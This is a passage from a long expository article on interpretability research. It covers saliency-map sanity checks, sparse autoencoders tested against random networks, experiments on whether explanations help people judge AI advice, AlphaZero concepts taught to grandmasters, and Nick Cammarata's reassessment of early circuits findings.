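| Plain gradient | Map changes (pass) | Worse than random | Map unchanged (pass) |
| Guided backpropagation | Map unchanged (fail) | Worse than random | Map unchanged (pass) |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline stays | Worse than random | Depends on the reference |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes (pass) | Good in a later test on small images | Not tested |

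### Disputes over the randomization test

Guided backpropagation did worst in the randomization test, and its defenders argued that the test was flawed. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that an MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may well do so too. The two maps would then match even if the method were perfect. Yona and Greenfeld call the task a *confounder* because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses.

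They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each image of a digit, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify what was added, if anything. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one determining the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in both cases, and its maps differed visibly from those for a random network.

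This evidence consists of example maps rather than scores, but it refutes the claim that guided backpropagation *never* depends on what a network has learned. It is less helpful for an ordinary photograph of one centered object, because Adebayo and colleagues' finding that an untrained network would produce much the same map still holds there.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made two further objections. The first is that noisy maps score well on the test. They proved that SSIM is lowest, on average, for uncorrelated maps, so a method that outputs fresh random noise each time gets an almost perfect score. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, which may partly explain why they do well.

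They also argued that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of a network's behavior intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomizing the layers above them can't make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after. Strong activations tend to stay influential after randomization. Suppose one group of inputs to a neuron is ten times as active as another group of the same size. By their theorem, if the strong group's total contribution under random weights is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Some networks have *skip connections*, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomized a layer in one such network and found that its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores.

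To show that the randomization test can mislead, Binder and colleagues covered the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and measured how fast the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, a method several of them had helped to invent, did clearly better than plain gradients and integrated gradients. They did not retrain the networks, so Hooker and colleagues' objection applies, although blurred patches look more like a network's training images than gray patches do. Binder and colleagues acknowledged that their test was imperfect.

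Their argument about intact lower layers doesn't apply to the last step of the original experiment. In that step, Adebayo and colleagues randomized every layer of Inception v3, and the guided backpropagation maps still didn't change. Both groups of critics also accept that a map meant to explain a network should depend on that network. Binder and colleagues recommended keeping the test as a yes-or-no check but no longer using it to rank methods, which seems right.

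Passing such a check shows that a saliency map depends on the network's weights, but not that it marks the pixels the network used, since noise also passes. Establishing the latter requires other evidence, such as tests with planted errors. For these images and this task, a map that fails provides little information about what the network learned, however sensible it looks.

### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

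The same problem returned with language models. Since 2023, researchers have mainly used *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) to try to separate the overlapping features that *Zoom In* described. An SAE is a second network trained to approximate a model's activations x as a sum Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ, where each dⱼ is the direction for one feature in a large dictionary and nearly all the strengths zⱼ are zero.

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model describe them. It reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active, and the accuracy of its predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

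In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well on automated interpretability metrics as features from trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only when they gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

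That last result suggests that SAEs can find easily described features in a random network, such as one for "Tuesday", because the network still turns the same word into similar activations each time. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each feature. The number grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but not in random models. The SAEs had therefore found something in the trained models that was missing from the random ones, but the standard score didn't reflect it.

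Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the SAE instead of the language model. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and prevented parts of the SAE from learning. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In a "soft-frozen" version, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those starting values.

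The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones, scoring 0.88 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts. One such edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan without changing its answer for the language spoken there. But soft-frozen SAEs are a weaker control than the word "frozen" implies, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has turned by about 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to the start, while unrelated directions in this 2,304-dimensional space rarely have a similarity above 0.05.

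The gap was larger with fully frozen directions, which are a stricter control. They scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing, against 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs, and accounted for 58% of the variation in the model's activations, compared with 85%. But they matched ordinary SAEs at 0.70 on one common test, which measures how well the best single feature identifies a concept such as positive sentiment. Among 73,728 random directions, some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

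Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%, nearly all of them common. So an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well while missing most of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues presented their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

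### Measuring the difference from a random network

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond, because it made a great many comparisons without correcting for chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability research has the same weakness, and they propose a numerical version of the control test. A researcher applies a method to the trained network and to B random ones. The p-value is the number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one, plus one, divided by B + 1. With 100 random networks, it can't be lower than 1/101, or about 0.01.

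Researchers also used random networks as a control for *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained on labeled examples to read a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of random networks. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words are common in positive reviews. When the probes identified parts of speech, only those on BERT's middle layers did better than those on random networks. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, but much of it comes from the words themselves rather than the layers' computation.

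The trained model did better in a third experiment, which examined an earlier finding that probes could read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. Méloux and colleagues kept a small Pythia model's trained word embeddings and randomized everything after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added geographical information that was not in the embeddings. The probe results don't show whether the model ever uses that information.

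## Experiments on whether explanations help people

An explanation can pass every control test without helping anyone, and no calculation on the network alone can establish whether it produces the justified trust that DARPA wanted. Researchers can test this directly by giving people a task with and without explanations and comparing how well they do. Most of these experiments have had disappointing results, including some in which the explanation was completely accurate.

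### How to picture what a neuron responds to

Feature visualizations are a good place to start, because their supporters argued for them in a way that experiments could check. The method that produces these synthetic images, *activation maximization*, works as follows:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record the chosen neuron's activation, a.
3. For every pixel i, calculate ∂a/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the activation changes with that pixel's brightness. Plain-gradient saliency maps use the same calculation, but start from the score for a class instead of a neuron inside the network.
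4. Change each pixel by a small multiple of its rate: xᵢ ← xᵢ + η ∂a/∂xᵢ, where η sets the size of the step.
5. Return to step 2, and stop once the activation is high enough.

Suppose a neuron's only inputs are two pixels and its activation is 3x₁ − x₂. The gradient is (3, −1), so each step brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. If both start at 0.5, the activation is 1. One step with η = 0.1 moves them to 0.8 and 0.4, and the activation doubles to 2. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so step 3 has to be repeated every time.

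Researchers also *regularize* the image, meaning they constrain it to keep it from turning into noise. One way is to shift the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements keep raising the activation. Researchers also generate several images for the same neuron and push them to differ from each other, in case the neuron responds to more than one thing.

Regularization makes the images readable, but it makes it hard to tell how much of an image comes from the network and how much from the engineer's choices. The images also show only what activates a neuron most, so a pattern that produces 70% of the maximum activation may never appear.

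Supporters of synthetic images still had good reason to prefer them to the obvious alternative, which is to pick the photographs from a large collection that activate the neuron most. Those photographs can mislead. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so nine photographs of dogs can't show which of the two the neuron detects. A synthetic image should contain only what activates the neuron. If so, people who have seen synthetic images should be better at predicting what activates the neuron than people who have seen photographs.

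### Predicting a neuron from pictures

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether reference images help people predict what activates a neuron in GoogLeNet, the network that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had visualized. They treated each channel, a grid of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image, as one neuron. Participants saw images that activated the neuron strongly and others that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

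In the first experiment, the ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. With photographs, participants were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any reference images, they did little better than guessing.

A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking. Participants who knew the technique did no better than those who didn't. In the first experiment, neurons hand-picked as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones. When participants saw only one reference image, as readers of many papers do, accuracy fell to 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph.

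The groups of 10 and 23 people were small, but the result held when the same researchers repeated part of the experiment online. Synthetic images helped people, but less than a method that needs no optimization and so takes less compute.

That first task didn't test the argument about dogs' eyes very directly, because the two photographs usually differed in many ways. For *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues therefore took one photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the neuron more. Someone who knows that the neuron detects eyes should choose the copy with the eyes visible.

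The researchers recruited 323 people online and analyzed data from 50 in each of five groups. The group with no reference images was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other four groups saw synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. They were right 66% to 68% of the time, with no significant difference between the four. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, also took it and scored at most six percentage points higher than the online participants.

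Even the gain over having no images is small compared with what simple rules achieve. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible is correct 63% of the time, as is always choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer area. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that the squares, which had a fixed size and shape, may have been too crude to separate an eye from a face. But the synthetic images had no advantage on the kind of question they were supposed to help with most.

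Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether the problem shrinks as networks grow. It might, because a larger network has more neurons and so less need to store several features in one neuron, and because networks trained on more images make decisions more like a person's. They repeated the first kind of task on 767 neurons from nine networks. The smallest was GoogLeNet, which was nearly ten years old and had 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 76,000 of their answers passed the quality checks.

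Participants' accuracy with photographs was around 80% for every network, and it was lower with synthetic images wherever the researchers tested them. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were slightly harder.

A small change to the task produced a more worrying result. Until then, the two photographs had been the ones in ImageNet that activated the neuron most and least. For two of the networks, the researchers instead chose less extreme photographs, taking the strongly activating one from around the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs, and fell nearly to 50% when they were synthetic. People had learned about the neuron's extremes from the reference images, but little about its ordinary behavior. Zimmermann and colleagues argued that the harder task was fair because activations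 tail off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top that might represent a different behavior. That argument isn't conclusive, since a neuron that responds to both cats and cars could also have a smooth distribution.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualizations show almost anything while barely changing how it classifies photographs.

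Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons this way would take over 200,000 answers from participants and cost about $25,000, which is one reason researchers now often have language models write and score descriptions of neurons. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models standing in for people can bypass the explanations they are supposed to use.

### Predicting a model's answers

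Most users care more about a system's answers than about its neurons. A model is *simulatable* if a person can predict what it will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) traces one formal version of this idea to DARPA's program. In a *forward* test, people predict the model's answer to an input. In a *counterfactual* test, they see an input, the model's answer and an explanation, then predict how the model will answer a changed version of the input.

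Tests of whether explanations help people predict a model's output are easy to run badly. LIME explanations include the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees the explanation of an input can tell what the model predicted. People can also score well by giving the correct answer, because a good model usually gives it too. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to avoid both problems. In the forward test, people predicted the model's output on inputs whose explanations they had not seen. Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs so that knowing the correct answer did not help people predict the model's.

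The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Of the two models used, one judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers to new inputs. They then studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions.

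Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. LIME lists the most influential words or facts. Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the model's answer when it applies. The prototype method uses a model that classifies each input by its similarity to known cases, and shows the closest one. The decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits to the input that eventually changes the answer. The fifth combines the other four.

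| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| *Accuracy before explanations* | *62.7%* | *70.7%* | *69.7%* | *63.1%* |

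The columns divide the same answers in two ways, by subject and by type of test. Only two of the 20 changes, LIME on income and the prototype method in the counterfactual test, are statistically significant at the 5% level. About one in 20 would pass that threshold by chance if no explanation had any effect. But the margins of error run from about 8 to 13 points either way, so the experiment rules out large benefits for most of the methods but could easily have missed a useful gain of five points.

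Students also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict which ones helped them. They rated the combination among the best, although it produced no clear improvement. Asking users whether they like an explanation therefore does not measure how useful it is.

### Following good advice and rejecting bad

The hardest test of justified trust is whether people notice when a system is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a formula that multiplied each feature, such as floor area, by a fixed amount and added the results. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula had either two features or eight, but both versions predicted the same price in nearly every case,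 so any difference in people's behavior had to come from the presentation.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of ten ordinary apartments and two unusual ones with the help of a model. Those who saw the formula of a two-feature model were best at guessing what the model would predict, as the researchers had expected. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box. On the ordinary apartments, participants' estimates would have been more accurate, on average, if they had adopted the model's price.

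The odd apartments exposed a weakness in the formula, which added $350,000 for every bathroom. The last one had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the predicted price was far too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though they had the information needed to spot it. For the other odd apartment, a real one with two bathrooms, those who saw the formula made worse estimates than those who didn't. People with no model at all did better than either group. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, gave much the same results.

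Many earlier studies had found that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) listed eight of these studies in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and noticed that in all eight, the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

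An explanation can look helpful because it raises accuracy, even if it doesn't help people tell good advice from bad. Suppose a person disagrees with an AI on 100 yes-or-no questions, and an explanation makes the person switch to the AI's answer in an extra 10% of cases, whether the AI is right or wrong. If the AI is right on 80 of the questions, the person gains eight correct answers and loses two. If the AI is right on 50, the person gains five and loses five, so accuracy doesn't change.

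Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw explanations, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or argued for an answer to the logic questions.

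In every group, people and the AI together did better than either alone. But explanations did not significantly improve on the confidence figure. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out. In a pilot study, highlighting the words both for and against the AI's answer weakened this pattern. The researchers then tried showing the case for the second-best answer only when the AI was unsure, but this didn't significantly improve the final decisions either.

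### Clinicians and biased predictions

One might expect more from doctors than from crowdworkers judging beer reviews, who have little at stake and no special training. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states. The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause (Physician's Weekly, 2023). They judged two cases without AI as a baseline. For six others they saw an AI's predictions, and the researchers randomly chose which clinicians would also see image-based explanations (AHRQ PSNet, 2024).

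The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models. The explanations exposed the bias by highlighting irrelevant parts of the chest X-ray, such as areas of low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan, where several of the researchers worked. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team meant these explanations to be obvious.

In an online survey of clinicians, diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline when participants saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary (2023). The 4.4-point gain includes the benefit of the predictions themselves, so it doesn't measure what the explanations added. The participants were also younger than average. Clinicians treating real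 patients might look more carefully, though they might also have less time.

Much of the later medical evidence is weak, but the stronger studies had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, judged only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it covered, to have a low risk of bias. The review describes one of the eight, in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans three times: alone, with an AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus a SmoothGrad saliency map. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%, respectively. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, even though the surgeons were seeing the scans for the third time, which should have favored the maps.

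Another of the eight had a more encouraging result. Among 118 people without medical expertise, explanations that showed how an image would have to change for the AI to change its answer scored higher than LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation on questionnaires about understanding, trust and satisfaction. But Hase and Bansal's results with students are a reason not to treat questionnaire answers as evidence of better decisions.

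Leaving out difficult cases can also produce favorable results. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a pilot study in which the system's advice was always correct. Such a study can show that people accept good advice, but not whether they would reject bad advice.

### Four chess grandmasters

The clearest success so far involved a different benefit, teaching people something new. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind chess program that learned by playing itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in the program's network that people lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

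They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activations. When AlphaZero considers a position, it compares its preferred line of play with weaker ones. At each move t, the preferred line produces activations z⁺ₜ and a weaker line produces z⁻ₜ. The researchers searched for the sparsest v, measured by the smallest Σ|vᵢ|, for which v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every move. For instance, if AlphaZero prefers a line because it makes the pieces more active, a direction that tracks piece activity would satisfy this condition. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

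This produced many candidates, most of them familiar or useless. To find concepts worth teaching, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct each remaining direction better than activations from grandmasters' games could, and dropped the 27.1% of remaining candidates for which this wasn't consistently true.

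Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
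| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). One puzzle gives an idea of what they were learning. A grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later. The grandmasters called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural".

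Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues reported an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 extra puzzles can't give one below about 0.3. At that minimum, the gain would still be well over twice its standard error, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

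The grandmasters may have learned the specific concepts, or they may have become more willing to look for strange moves in general, a possibility that Schut and colleagues raised. A control group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped show which. The researchers ran this control only on an earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved much less with random positions, and not on people. Because so few world champions were available, they chose to test more concepts instead, and they described the result as a proof of concept.

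It may also be hard to repeat outside chess. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarizes an article noting that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A grandmaster can use an idea without being able to explain it, but scientists have to explain their methods to colleagues.

### Explanations, tasks or people

For neuron visualization, the explanations seem to be much of the problem. People did better on the same task with the same neurons when they saw photographs instead of synthetic images, so the synthetic images left out something people could have used.

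Unfaithfulness can't fully explain why explanations failed to help people make decisions, because a completely faithful explanation failed too. The formula that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants was the model itself, so it could not misrepresent the model. Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations written by human experts and found no significant gain over showing the AI's confidence.

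Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found good evidence that attention was part of the problem. In their third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than participants in the first two experiments had. In the fourth, seeing the formula was again a disadvantage, but this disadvantage almost vanished for participants who read a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, even though the formula was the same. The researchers concluded that the extra detail had probably overwhelmed people and made them overlook the strange number of bathrooms.

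People also tend to take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the answer is right. *Directions in Interpretability* (Fong, 2023) describes HIVE, a study that tested four ways of explaining image classifiers, with 50 people in each experiment. For two methods that justify an answer by pointing to similar images, more than half of the participants were fairly or somewhat confident in the prediction even when it was wrong. In another task, participants used explanations to choose the correct class. When the classifier was wrong, they chose correctly about 25% of the time, the same as guessing.

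Part of the problem is that an account of how a model reached its answer often doesn't reveal whether the answer is correct. A saliency map that highlights the lungs is equally consistent with a correct and an incorrect diagnosis of pneumonia. To catch an error, the clinician has to diagnose the patient independently, and a clinician who can do that may have little need for the map. The biased models in Jabbour and colleagues' study were an exception, because explanations that highlighted bone should have revealed the bias. The clinicians still didn't benefit from them, which is the strongest evidence that the problem lies partly with the people using the explanations.

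The chess experiment avoided the problem of over-reliance because the grandmasters received no advice in the final round, so they could do well only if they had learned something. They also had great expertise, plenty of time and worked examples to study, while most participants in the other experiments had only a few seconds or minutes and had already been given an answer.

Some users want to learn in this way. The HIVE researchers also interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. Everyone wanted practical information, such as how confident the app was and what its limits were. Only people who knew a lot about AI or were keen on birds wanted to know how the app worked, and the bird enthusiasts wanted to know how it told similar species apart. A heatmap over the bird did not answer that question, and some users complained that it showed which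 parts of the picture mattered without explaining why.

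## The founding examples of circuits, examined again

Researchers tested feature visualizations on thousands of people, but the circuits program that grew out of that work rested mainly on a few worked examples. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped find those examples at OpenAI, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread the most influential ones. If he is right, much of the field spent years working around a problem that was smaller than it looked.

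### Three claims and their examples

*Zoom In* made three claims, about features, circuits and their recurrence in different networks, and supported them mainly with examples from InceptionV1, the image classifier also known as GoogLeNet.

The best evidence for the first claim was a family of *curve detectors*, neurons that each respond to curved edges at one angle. Olah and colleagues synthesized images for these neurons, collected the photographs that activated them most, and ran drawings of curves through the network. As they rotated a curve, one neuron's activation fell and the activation of the neuron tuned to the next angle rose. They also read the incoming weights, then built a working imitation of the curve detectors by setting weights by hand. Their evidence for the second claim was the car neuron that combines windows above with wheels below, and their evidence for the third was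 curve detectors in other image networks.

A more troubling example came from the layer after the car neuron. Olah and colleagues expected to find a better car neuron there, but the car neuron instead fed into a group of neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons, which later neurons could recover. Few photographs show both a dog and a car, so the two uses would rarely interfere with each other.

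The other famous case was a neuron that responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* says there is "usually a simple explanation" for neurons that look mysterious at first, but it makes an exception for this one and denies that the neuron was responding to something cats and cars have in common.

### Superposition and the move away from neurons

The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, the observation that a neuron responds to seemingly unrelated things, from superposition, a theory of why it does. In the comments, one reader imagines someone who has never heard of entropy studying a neuron that tracks it. The neuron's activation rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix, so this person concludes that it tracks two separate things.

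According to the theory, a network with too few neurons for its features overlaps features that seldom occur together. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic showed that very small networks do this. One such network, which the blog Astral Codex Ten explains in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, fits five features into two neurons. The two neurons' activations define a point on a plane, and the features' directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart.

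Suppose only feature 1 is present, with strength 1. The point then scores 1 along feature 1's direction, cos 72° ≈ 0.31 along the two neighboring directions, and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 along the other two. If later neurons respond only to scores above 0.31, they detect only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both present with strength 1, each scores 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and the later neurons miss both. They also detect feature 2 by mistake, because it lies between the other two and scores 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 even though it is absent. Overlapping directions are therefore useful only when most features are absent most of the time.

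These experiments showed that networks *can* overlap features, but left open whether InceptionV1 or large language models do. Many people inferred that they do, because a large model must represent far more things than it has neurons. A forum comment, *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition*, argues that if features are rare and training is long enough, "it simply is inefficient to not have some form of superposition".

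Early attempts to count readable neurons also suggested that they were uncommon in language models. In 2023, OpenAI used one language model to describe the neurons of another, in a project that Cammarata had started. OpenAI found about 1.7% of the neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The same year, Anthropic's researchers scored neurons in a small one-layer language model on a rubric out of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

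Anthropic (2023) published that score in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which cites the cat-and-car neuron in its opening and concludes that the individual neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". Anthropic's researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of features that can each combine many neurons. Much of the field followed, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, tens of millions of dollars went into this work.

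### What Cammarata now thinks he saw

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the dog-and-car example. Hiding a feature among other neurons is useful only if later neurons retrieve it, and he says no later neurons use the combination that would recover the car feature. He now explains the connections as ordinary generalization and composition. The dog-and-car example was the only such circuit that the team showed or that he ever saw, and he knows of no others published since.

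He also thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. The team had ruled out this kind of shared feature.

When the circuits researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata has since retrained the network with now-standard architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He attributes the earlier result to poor learning in the deep layers, which looked even worse because the tools for studying them were weak.

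Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from varying the size of the network. If networks represent unrelated features with the same neurons when they run short, the smallest networks should be the hardest to interpret. Cammarata trained networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. Smaller networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarizes two further results from the essay: layers restricted to very few neurons seemed to stay interpretable, and sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

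Zimmermann and colleagues found that newer networks were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which is evidence against the claim that newer designs are easier to read. The two findings could both be correct, since their participants had only a few pictures to go on, while Cammarata had months. But his percentages depend heavily on his own judgment of what is legible. A simple check would be to show other people neurons from the old and the retrained InceptionV1 without telling them which is which.

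For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron's activation in such models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts each sign as a separate *pole*. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% have two related functions. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

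He attributes most of the apparent mixtures to what he calls *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron that detects one narrow pattern gradually comes to detect related ones too. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The mixture looks arbitrary in the finished neuron, but each step was small. If the patterns a neuron detects grew out of one another in this way, researchers can study the neuron directly. If the network combined features arbitrarily, they would have to untangle it first, because knowing which features share a neuron wouldn't help.

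This is also the part of his argument that most needs a control test. An imaginative person can connect almost any two things through a chain of small steps, and a V shape is not much to have in common. Researchers could make up random mixtures of jobs and check whether judges who don't know which mixtures are real find convincing links in the random ones too.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% is imprecise. It depends on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The figure also depends on what counts as one thing, such as whether to group similar idioms in two languages. His tools make mistakes as well. One attributed unrelated functions to the *Titanic* neuron because it used only earlier text, when the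 neuron was often responding to the likelihood that "boat" would come next. He included a number mainly because early reviewers felt they had no reference point without one.

### Other evidence about neurons

Support for neurons had appeared months before the essay. Most of this work concerns the neurons in a language model's *MLP blocks*, which process each position in a text separately. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce. They used the neurons to trace circuits without training a second network.

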